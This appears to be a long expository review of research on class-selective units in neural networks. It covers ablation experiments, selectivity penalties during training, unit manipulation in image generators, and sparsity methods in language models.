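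Amjad and colleagues explain only part of their conflict with Morcos and colleagues, though they consider it resolved. Their explanation may well apply to the MNIST result of 0.095, which pools two layers. It doesn't fit the convolutional networks, where Morcos and colleagues had already separated the layers and found a negative relationship in the early ones. Those networks also used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found a weak link between information and importance in their own experiments with batch normalization.

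Some of the positive result comes from units that never fire. In one CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing the other 180 had almost no effect. Any sensible measure would rank the inactive units last, so this result is only weak evidence of how well mutual information ranks the active ones.

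The second measure, "Kullback-Leibler selectivity", also differs from selectivity as the term is used in this dispute. For each class, it compares how often the unit fires on that class with how often it fires overall, expresses the difference in bits, and takes the largest value over all classes. In the dog example, a perfect dog unit would score 2. Unit A scores 0.68 and unit B only 0.10, although B, unlike A, fires only for dogs. Because the measure penalizes missed dogs heavily, the finding that it predicts damage within a layer supports saliency at least as much as selectivity.

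In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues repeated the test with the original index on ten ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They divided each network into four modules and removed channels from one module at a time. In the first three modules, removing the most selective channels first reduced accuracy less than removing channels in random order. In the last module, it reduced accuracy more, as one would expect so close to the output.

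This is the best evidence that the 2018 finding was not just an effect of pooling or redundancy. If selective channels were dispensable only because other selective channels compensated for their loss, removing them all in turn should have revealed this. But each module still contains several layers with different average selectivity, so a milder form of Simpson's paradox remains possible.

Redundancy also makes it more informative to remove a whole group of units that share a function. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, researchers silenced groups of similarly tuned units, such as all the face-selective units in a network. Recognition declined more where the silenced units had been more active (*r* = −0.61).

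### Units that do a little harm

A unit that looks useless by itself can also be important in combination with others. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units that are each active on half the images of each of two classes, so neither is informative alone. But if an image belongs to the first class exactly when only one of the units is active, the pair determines the class. Removing either unit then reduces the network to guessing, even though each has zero saliency and selectivity.

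Conversely, removing a selective unit could improve the network's performance. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, looked for this effect in AlexNet and VGG-19. They deleted each of the 4,096 units in layers fc6 and fc7, one at a time, and measured the change in the loss on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored selectivity with nearly the same index and with sparseness, which is high if a few images account for most of a unit's activity. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the increase in loss.

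| Layer | Selectivity index | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

All the correlations are negative, even though these layers are close to the output, where Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training may explain the discrepancy. Simpson's paradox can't explain it, because they analyzed each layer separately.

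Deleting some selective units improved performance. Deleting one fc6 unit with an index of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.051%, whereas deleting a unit with an index of 0.71 raised it by 0.293%. These changes are very small, and Kanda and colleagues measured them only on the five photographs in each category that the networks handled best.

In AlexNet's fc6 layer, deleting any one of 597 units with above-median selectivity lowered the loss. The deletion typically made the network worse on the unit's own category and better on the others. A plausible cause is false alarms, where a unit fires on images outside its category. The monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined, in the same layer, fires on more than 120,000 images of other things. Whatever such a unit adds to the monarch score on those images is noise, and an average over a thousand categories gives that noise a lot of weight.

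When Kanda and colleagues reduced a layer to 1,000 units in various mixtures, accuracy was best with some selective and some unselective units and worse with only one kind. They therefore do not conclude that networks should do without selective units. "Unselective" here means only that a unit's index is below the median of about 0.9. Even the unit with an index of 0.71 responded about six times as strongly to its favourite category as to the average of the rest.

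### Selective for a feature instead of a class

Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment by Ukita, who ranked the filters of a convolutional network by how selective they were for edge orientation. In the early layers, removing the orientation-selective filters harmed classification more than removing unselective ones. In deeper layers, removing filters had little effect overall.

Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective units mattered least in the early layers, but units there that are selective for a feature can still be important. A filter for vertical edges responds to table legs, tree trunks and buses, so it is highly selective for a feature but hardly selective for any class. Removing it lowers accuracy on the many classes it helps identify. A filter in the same layer that favours one class may respond to something like a background colour, which helps the network classify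 few images and misleads it on others.

Later work also found feature-selective units that matter in other networks. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports filters in VGG-16 and AlexNet that respond selectively to pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures, although both networks had been trained only to recognize objects. Lesions showed that these filters were functionally significant for processing emotion. This is narrower than importance for overall accuracy, and detecting it depends on choosing a task that matches what the units respond to.

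## Removing single units and measuring the loss class by class

An average over hundreds of classes can hide a large loss in one of them. Morcos and colleagues had found that selective units were no more important than others for overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore repeated the experiment and recorded the accuracy for each class.

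They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and on the 365 scene classes of Places. They removed a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero. Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall loss in accuracy is the plain average of the class losses. For each unit they also recorded the worst class loss, the largest loss in any one class.

### The bed unit and the waterfall unit

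Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer (conv5) of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowers overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes totals about 73 points, with a wide margin for rounding, and these two classes account for 38 of them.

Another unit responds to waterfalls. Removing it costs the class "waterfall" 50 points and also hurts "fountain" and "hot spring".

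In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background hurt classification most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These classes have little in common apart from the lettering they tend to carry, which may be what the unit detects.

Zhou and colleagues picked these examples for their clarity, but the pattern is common. In the convolutional layers they plotted for the Places network, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Yet for more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Each removal also slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, which had no meaningful connection to what the unit responded to.

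### Selectivity as a predictor of the worst loss

In the Places network, as in the other study, removing units with a higher class selectivity index reduced overall accuracy less. However, removing these units caused a larger accuracy loss in whichever class was hurt most.

Zhou and colleagues call this second relationship particularly strong, while Barrett and colleagues, whose review Morcos co-wrote, call it relatively weak. They report a correlation of about −0.22 (negative because a loss counts as a negative change), which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but removing many others did little harm even to the most affected class.

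It is also unclear whether selectivity itself explains the class losses. Zhou and colleagues tested a second measure, the correlation between a unit's activation and the probability that the network assigns to a class. This measure is closer to saliency, and it predicted the worst class loss about as well as selectivity did. A unit's best overlap score (IoU) with a visual concept was a weaker predictor.

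The sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both kinds of loss. Meyes and colleagues likewise found that a unit's incoming weights indicate its importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) qualifies this with experiments on individual weights, in which the largest weights mattered most when removed alone, but smaller ones became increasingly important when removed in groups.

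Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most. They trained five AlexNets from different random starting points, fitted a simple classifier to the conv5 units of three of them, and tested it on the other two. The classifier received a unit's score for every class or concept.

| Scores given to the classifier | Most damaged class predicted correctly |
|---|---|
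| Overlap with each concept | 38.67% |
| Correlation with each class | 38.28% |
| Selectivity for each class | 38.08% |
| All three combined | 39.06% |

A random guess among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, so a unit's activity contains a good deal of information about its role. Always guessing the class that is harmed most often would be a stricter baseline, since some scene classes may lose accuracy whichever unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues don't report how accurate that would be. They note that concept overlap did best, but its lead over the other two measures is two or three units out of 512 (256 in each test network).

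### How much of the worst loss is noise

The largest of 365 class losses will look large even if removing the unit doesn't systematically hurt any class. Removing a unit shifts the scores slightly, so some borderline images change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Suppose 4% of the images in every class change, with both directions equally likely. The average class loses nothing, but chance alone will make the worst class lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy with 200 test images per class, or about 6 with 100. Zhou and colleagues report 200 images per scene, while a later paper from the same group reports 100 in the validation set for the same 365 scenes.

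With 200 images per class, removing one unit would have to change the result for about 23% of the images for chance alone to produce a typical worst loss of 10 points. With 100 per class, the figure is 12%. That seems a lot for one unit out of 256, so most of the losses above 10 points probably include a real effect, although noise must have pushed some units above 10. The losses of 23 and 50 points are much too large to be noise. The ImageNet results should be read more cautiously, because each class has only 50 test images and the worst loss is taken over a thousand classes. Random changes in the results for 4% of the images would produce a worst loss of about 10 points.

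Zhou and colleagues' best safeguard was to remove random directions. As in the rotation test of Network Dissection, they replaced the units of a layer with random mixtures of those units. They set one mixture to zero and reversed the rotation, so that the rest of the network received its usual input minus that one direction. The worst class loss for a random direction, like that for a unit, is the largest of 365 noisy numbers, so noise inflates both in the same way. If noise explained the results, removing units and removing random directions should have done similar damage.

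In AlexNet's conv5 and in the last block of ResNet-18, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. A rotation keeps the layer's total squared activity the same, so on average a random direction carries as much of it as a unit does. The larger losses therefore can't come from removing more activity. The gap in overall accuracy was so small that Zhou and colleagues magnified the scale a thousand times to make it visible.

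Zhou and colleagues' test of groups of units has a weaker control. For each class, they removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy most, then repeated this with the remaining units. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference. But the random sets weren't selected for the harm they caused, whereas a search for harmful combinations will pick up some that are harmful only by chance on the images used for the search. Zhou and colleagues don't mention using separate images to choose the units and to measure the damage, so the true losses are probably somewhat smaller.

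In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped neurons by their connections or by correlated activity, without using the damage caused by removing them. They then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Unusually important groups appeared more often than expected by chance, but the typical group was not always more important than a random one. The neurons in a group tended to share visual features but not class labels.

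Controls of this kind also help in judging small effects in newer models. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and removed five neurons linked to reliable answers. Removing any one of them changed nothing. Removing all five lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points overall and by 8.3 points on identifying objects, while removing five random neurons had no effect. However, the test had 200 questions, so the overall loss was a net four answers.

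### Batch normalization and dropout

How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single unit did less damage to the worst-affected classes. Networks with batch normalization also have fewer concept detectors, as Network Dissection had found.

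Dropout had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the conv5 units in each training batch, which lowered the finished network's accuracy by 2 points. The largest class losses from removing single conv5 units became much smaller, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a concept. When half of the layer is missing during training, recognition of a class such as waterfalls can't depend on one unit.

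In the layer below, which had no dropout, the worst class losses increased. Zhou and colleagues regard this as compensation. If they are right, dropout partly moved the class-specific units down a layer instead of removing them.

### When another class suffers

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that when Zhou and colleagues removed single units, the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for, although a label such as "waterfall unit" suggests that removing the unit should mainly reduce accuracy on waterfalls. They add that gains in other classes can offset the loss and leave overall accuracy unchanged.

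One reason for the mismatch is that the loss in accuracy depends on how far the correct class leads its nearest rival. Suppose a unit, through equal weights, adds 4 to the bedroom score on pictures of bedrooms and 1 to the youth hostel score on pictures of youth hostels. Bedrooms lead their nearest rival by 6, and youth hostels lead theirs by 0.5. Without the unit, the network still classifies the bedrooms correctly, by a margin of 2, but misclassifies the youth hostels. We would therefore label the unit "bedroom" by its selectivity index but "youth hostel" by ablation. A similar difference in margins could explain why removing the real bed unit hurt youth hostels more than bedrooms.

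A unit can also respond to a class and count as evidence *against* it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured each unit's contribution, which combines its activity with the effect of that activity on the output and can be negative. They grouped units that are active together and, separately, units that contribute together, then removed the groups most closely correlated with a class. In ResNet-50, they could stop the network from recognizing the class by removing fewer units when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activity.

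In the deeper half of a vision transformer, an image network built on attention instead of convolution, removing the activity-based groups of units hurt recognition of other classes more than recognition of the class they tracked. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these units suppress the class they respond to. Each trial used only ten target classes with ten images each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect holds up, a unit's high correlation with a class doesn't establish whether the unit helps or hinders the network in recognizing that class.

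Results for audio networks are also mixed. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) looked for neurons that fire mostly for a few classes of sound. Removing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed the others only slightly, whereas removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. But when they removed 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, the change they reported was an improvement on country and pop. They suspect that the network had relied too heavily on these neurons and misclassified other genres as classical or jazz.

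Researchers can better predict which task will suffer when units are removed if they choose those units by their effect on the output. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) used such a method to find neurons that matter for only one of four tasks in a vision-language model. Removing them lowered performance on their own task by 2.7% to 6.5%. Performance on the other tasks changed by at most 2.7% and improved more often than it declined.

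### The twenty units behind a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied how many units a class depends on. They used a VGG-16 trained on Places, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images. They then removed sets of units and measured the effect on new images, which avoids the selection problem in the earlier group test.

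Their measure is accuracy at telling whether a picture shows a given scene, with equal weight on pictures that do and pictures that don't. Random guessing scores 50%. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives the informedness used for the butterfly units. The table shows the results for "ski resort".

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Informedness | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
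| None | 81.4% | 0.63 | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | 0.28 | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 0.07 | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 0.55 | 2.1% |

Without 20 units, the network can hardly recognize a ski resort but does almost as well as before on everything else. When all the other units are removed instead, it still recognizes most ski resorts but fails on nearly every other scene. The other classes behave similarly. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 percentage points.

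The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which all fit the class. But Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one, and looked at the labels afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a class depends on few units in this layer, but it gives only indirect evidence that the labels describe what those units do.

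Further evidence comes from adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it. When an attack turned a ski resort into a "bedroom", activity fell in units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activity changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class and the false one, although the attack algorithm had no information about which units these were.

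### Units with clear labels serve many classes

Bau and colleagues also counted how many classes each unit was important for. A unit was important for a class if it was among the four units whose removal did the most damage to that class. Units that were important for many classes matched visual concepts best, with higher IoU scores than units that were important for one class or none.

A snow unit, like a filter for vertical edges, can help with many classes without being selective for any of them. Zhou and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the weaker link between IoU and the worst class loss. Alternatively, some units may be stronger than others. A unit with a clean signal and large outgoing weights would match a concept well and also affect many classes.

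Even the well-matched units are far from perfect detectors. Unit 150 responds to aeroplanes, although no class in the training set is called "aeroplane". With a suitable threshold, it separates ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. This corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, lower than the 0.82 of the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues refused to call a detector. Bau and colleagues still call unit 150 an aeroplane detector, so the two groups disagree partly about what "detector" means.

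### Switching objects on and off in an image generator

Changing a unit in a generator can change the picture, whereas a classifier's units respond to objects already in it. Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic images that a second network, trained to separate real images from generated ones, will classify as real. These image generators are old and small by current standards, but they allow a direct test of labels. The researchers chose units because of their IoU with an object and then checked whether the units produced it.

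Removing the 20 units that best matched trees from one layer of a generator of church scenes shrank the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The effect was quite specific to trees, but nearly half of the tree area survived, so other units must also produce trees. Similarly, in a generator of kitchens, a unit for parts of windows was inactive in many images that contained large windows, so other units must also produce windows.

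Switching units on also changed the image, but the effect depended on location. Forcing 20 door units to a high value added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it, and worked especially well where there was already a window. The same change almost never produced a door in a tree or in the sky. The later layers evidently combine the door signal with its surroundings, so activating the door units isn't enough by itself to produce a door.

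The group had developed these methods in an earlier paper, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, which also searched for influential units directly, since a unit that matches an object need not cause it. For a set of units, they defined

average causal effect = share of object pixels with the units on − share with the units off

and normalized it by how common the object is. There are far too many possible sets to try each one, so they gave every unit a setting between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the settings together to maximize the effect, with a penalty that kept them small. The units with the highest settings formed the set.

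In generated conference rooms, removing 20 of a layer's 512 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs but that curtains are optional. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, which nearly always have them.

Redundancy could produce the same result. In a generator of living rooms, the researchers found 65 units in one layer that matched sofas, so removing 20 would leave most of them. If essential objects generally have more units, both explanations could be true. Removing larger sets of chair units would help tell them apart.

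The same paper compared removing units that seemed to cause visible flaws with removing random units. People looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and picked 20 units whose images contained obvious errors. Removing these units reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the images made without the random units.

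## Training networks to have more or less selectivity

Ablation has another limit besides redundancy. Removing units from a trained network can show how much the network relies on them, but not whether it had to develop them, because the rest of the network adapted to them during training. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers from scratch while penalizing or rewarding class selectivity, and compared the accuracy of the finished networks.

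### A selectivity term in the loss

Leavitt and Morcos added a selectivity term to the cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally minimize:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

The mean selectivity is the class selectivity index averaged over the feature maps in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that the wide later layers don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, where every unit represents a class by design.

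If α is zero, training is unchanged. A negative α adds selectivity to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive α makes training increase it. The size of α determines how much selectivity counts relative to cross-entropy. At α = −1, lowering the mean selectivity by 0.1 reduces the loss as much as lowering the cross-entropy by 0.1. The index suits this purpose because it is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter it.

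Penalizing selective units should raise accuracy if they harm the network, lower it if the network depends on them, and leave it unchanged if they are a by-product.

### Less selectivity at little or no cost

The table shows results for three networks, each averaged over 20 training runs. The third column shows how many times as strongly a unit with the mean index responds to the class that activates it most as to the other classes.

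| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Favourite class against the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (α = 0) | 2.1 | 51.57% |
| | 0.22 (α = −1) | 1.6 | 53.60% |
| | 0.12 (α = −3) | 1.3 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 (α = 0) | 1.6 | baseline |
| | about 0.09 | 1.2 | no loss |
| | about 0.01 | 1.02 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 (α = 0) | 2.1 | baseline |
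| | about 0.07 | 1.15 | 0.5 points lower |
| | 0.03 | 1.06 | about 1 point lower |

Only ResNet18 improved, with higher accuracy than normal at every α from −0.1 to −2.5. Its accuracy fell increasingly below normal once the mean selectivity dropped under 0.10.

The ResNet20 result is the stronger evidence that selective units are dispensable, even though accuracy didn't rise. With a mean index of 0.22, up to 44% of units could still have an index of 0.5 or more, so the best ResNet18 could contain many selective units. ResNet20's mean of 0.01 limits that share to 2%, so the network lost only about 2 points of accuracy with almost no class-selective units in its hidden layers.

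The benefit depended on the layer. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity only in the first three layers, ResNet18 improved and ResNet20 barely changed. In the last three layers, the same penalty improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, and only for a narrow range of α, while ResNet20 got worse. This fits the ablation results, in which class-selective units mattered least in early layers.

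### More selectivity at a high cost

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest weight tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. Rewarding selectivity in the last three layers also lowered accuracy, although the output layer just above them has to be class-selective.

Training can also raise the index in unhelpful ways, and Leavitt and Morcos checked for two of them. In ResNet20, the reward left many units dead, outputting zero for every image. A variant of the ReLU that avoids constant zero output revived all of them, but accuracy still collapsed. Units might also reach a high index by outputting zero for nearly every image, as unit B does in the invented dog example. But at α = 0.7, where ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, most of its units still responded to more than 80% of images.

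These controls make it likely that the selectivity itself lowered accuracy. Requiring selectivity in every layer stops units from detecting edges or textures that many classes share, so the drop is not very surprising. The result shows that more selectivity than usual is harmful, which is narrower than the conclusion that selectivity is not "sufficient" for good performance.

### Whether the selectivity only moved

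A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its activity, as in the Network Dissection experiment. No single unit would then be selective, but weighted combinations of units still would be.

Leavitt and Morcos first tested whether the penalty only rotated the activity. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures how different two sets of activations are, ignoring any rotation or other reversible linear change. If the penalty only rotated the activity, a penalized network should differ from an ordinary one no more than it differs from another penalized network that started from different random weights. The difference from ordinary networks was larger at every α except −0.1 in ResNet18, and at every α in ResNet20, so the penalty did more than rotate the activity. But because CCA doesn't measure selectivity, it can't show that selectivity is what disappeared.

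The second test was a search in each layer for the rotation that would make the resulting combinations of units as class-selective as possible. This gives an estimated upper bound on the selectivity hidden in the layer. Averaged over the network, the bound fell as the penalty grew.

In the last two convolutional layers of both networks, though, the bound hardly changed, so selectivity was still available in combinations of units. This is expected, because the output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activity below it, and it can separate the classes only if some weighted sums do so. The networks therefore needed class-selective directions near the output, even though they could do without class-selective units there.

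A network can also avoid the penalty by adding a constant to a unit's outputs. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, so its index is 1. If training adds 2 to all its outputs, they become 3 and 2, and the index falls to 0.2. The next layer can subtract the constant, so the unit is as informative about dogs as before. Two of the checks suggest that this isn't the full explanation. The search for rotations subtracts each combination's minimum before scoring it, which removes any added constant. The penalty also lowered precision among a unit's top images, which depends only on their order and so can't be changed by adding a constant.

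### Corrupted images and adversarial attacks

In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the same kind of networks on images corrupted by blur, noise and similar damage. At α = −2, ResNet18's accuracy on these images rose from 13.5% to 17%, and it improved on all 15 types of corruption. Conversely, a training method that makes networks more robust to corruption reduced their selectivity.

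Against adversarial attacks, less selective networks did worse. A designer who wants robustness therefore can't simply minimize selectivity.

### How far "neither necessary nor sufficient" reaches

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for these networks to work. They caution that their evidence comes only from convolutional networks that classify images in benchmark datasets. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical review, fairly summarizes the result as showing that selectivity is not needed for better performance.

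Meta AI, where both researchers worked, goes further in a 2020 summary for general readers. It asks whether selectivity helps a network function or is just a by-product. It argues that if a network without cat neurons can recognize cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons.

If a network trained without cat neurons still performs well, that doesn't show that cat neurons are unimportant in a network that has them, because the two networks may work differently. The ski resort experiment of Bau and colleagues shows that an ordinary network can depend heavily on 20 units for one class. Even if selectivity were only a by-product, it could still be informative about how the network works.

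The result also concerns selectivity for classes, and many useful labels for units are not classes. A unit that responds equally to half of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet and to nothing else has a class selectivity index of only 0.34, however cleanly it detects a feature those classes share. The penalty barely discourages such a unit, but it does discourage units for concepts confined to a few classes, since a unit that responds equally to 20 of the 200 has an index of 0.83. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about units for "bird", but little about units for edges or common textures.

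### Turning intuitions into tests

In the position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that interpretability researchers too often trust methods because the results look meaningful, and they treat single-unit studies as one example. A striking picture of what excites a unit encourages researchers to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit has a distinct function, and that the unit is typical of the network. They write that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring".

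Their other example is the pixel-based saliency map. Several methods for making these maps produced nearly the same picture after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. The maps looked plausible largely because they emphasized edges, which people also notice.

As a remedy, they show how to strengthen a hypothesis about selective units in stages. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" can't be tested because "foundation" is undefined. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without mattering. Predicting that accuracy will fall when researchers remove them is better. The strongest version is specific to a feature, such as curves: removing a curve-selective unit will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity. It also includes an alternative hypothesis that if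 networks rely more on combinations of units, removing a curve-selective combination should lower accuracy more than removing a single unit.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had already done part of this test by measuring the loss for each class and comparing units with random directions. But a random direction is a weak baseline because it isn't selective for anything. The proposed comparison is also an ablation, so it can only test what a trained network relies on, not what it had to learn.

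### Selective units in the first epoch

Ranadive and colleagues studied early training to find out why networks learn class-selective units if they can do without them. They followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (full passes through the training images) on ImageNet.

Selectivity rose sharply within about a fifth of the first epoch. In the first three of the network's four modules, it then declined over the next few epochs and leveled off. In the last module it stayed high, at about 0.7, compared with about 0.4 in the third module and 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two. The selective units found in the earlier modules of a trained network may therefore be left over from the start of training.

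To test whether the early peak matters, they penalized selectivity in the first three modules with α = −20, much heavier than most penalties in the 2020 study. Accuracy fell sharply when the penalty applied from the beginning, but was almost normal when it began at epoch 5. Starting the penalty after a single epoch also did little harm, which suggests that the first epoch is critical. With α = −1, the starting point made little difference.

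Activity in early and late layers was very similar during the first few epochs. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the network behaves almost like a linear function at this stage, so late layers could pick up class signals directly from early ones as a crude shortcut.

Other evidence for a critical period is weaker. Removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, at least in the first and third modules. But even when this damage peaked, removing units in random order did more, as it did in the finished networks. The harm from the penalty was also not permanent, because a network trained with it for only the first four epochs had caught up by epoch 20.

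The penalty may also have disrupted training more generally. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy of a network guessing among 1,000 classes (6.9). The first updates may do more to reduce selectivity than to learn the classes. Rewarding selectivity early on also lowered accuracy, and both interventions made the network predict a few classes too often. Training with an equally heavy penalty on a property unrelated to classes would show how much of the harm comes from the missing selectivity.

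### Assigning filters to classes

Training for selectivity reduces a network's performance less if it is applied only to layers that suit it. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it only to the last convolutional layer. In some epochs, a gate multiplies each filter's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the image's true class. These numbers are learned during training, which pushes most of them towards zero, so each filter's signal gets through for only one class or a few. The gates are not used in the other epochs or in testing.

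On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.9% with this training and 91.7% without it. On ImageNet, it was 67.8% with the training and 69.8% without it. This loss in accuracy on ImageNet is far smaller than the collapse that Leavitt and Morcos observed, probably because the gates affect only one layer and let similar classes share filters.

Liang and colleagues measure their success by each filter's highest mutual information with any class, averaged over the filters. This average rose from 0.11 to 0.16 on CIFAR-10. They call it class-specificity, but it measures saliency, because a filter equally informative about five classes scores as well as one informative about a single class.

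*Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) describes networks that also learn which channels belong to which class, but train without sending errors backwards through the layers. With 60% of the usual channels, a VGG network reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for an earlier method with fixed assignments. Both figures are well below Liang and colleagues' results with conventional training, so the improvement is only over other forward-only networks.

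### Suppressing single-concept neurons in language models

For language models, the argument against selective units began with comparisons of models of different sizes. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) describes neurons selective for French in three Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Deactivating one of these neurons raised the loss mainly on French text. The paper takes the results as a hint that larger, better models rely less on such neurons, and proposes suppressing them in small models.

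Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, extended the method from fine-tuning to pretraining, with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and report that it is effective. They confirmed that neurons in larger Pythia models score lower on their measure of monosemanticity, the property of responding to one concept only. For each activation, the measure is

score = (activation − neuron's mean activation)² / variance

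This formula does not include concepts, so a neuron that outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest scores about 99 whenever it fires, whether those inputs share one concept or ten. Suppressing high scores therefore suppresses rare, strong activations in general. Wang and colleagues track part of this side effect by counting how many of the suppressed activations occur on inputs without the neuron's main feature. Even so, any benefit could come from less sparse activity rather than from fewer single-concept neurons. The trend with size is also only a correlation, since large models differ from small ones in many other ways.

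### Language models built to have interpretable units

Other researchers increase the number of single-concept units by limiting how many units can be active. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models in which all but the last two layers keep only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations and set the rest to zero.

The measure of selectivity was token entropy, which is low if a neuron responds to few of the 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the vocabulary. Entropy was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers and more than 9 in the early layers of an ordinary model. An entropy of 6 to 7 corresponds to an equal response to roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens, and an entropy of 9.4 to about 12,000. The neurons in the sparse layers were much more selective, but still far from responding to only one word each.

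In Takahashi and colleagues' largest model, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with mostly four options, fell from 64% to 33% with the constraint, not far above guessing. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 9.3 to 11.6. These results don't support their claim that the constraint does not materially degrade performance.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections instead. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections. They trained the models on Python code and searched each one for the smallest part, or circuit, that could do a simple task. The circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

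One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It uses one neuron that is active on both kinds of mark and another that is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. The second neuron is highly informative but not selective for one kind of mark, since its sign indicates which kind is present. Across all the training text, some of the circuit's components had a single meaning and others did not. Among models of a given size, those with sparser weights also made worse predictions, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones.

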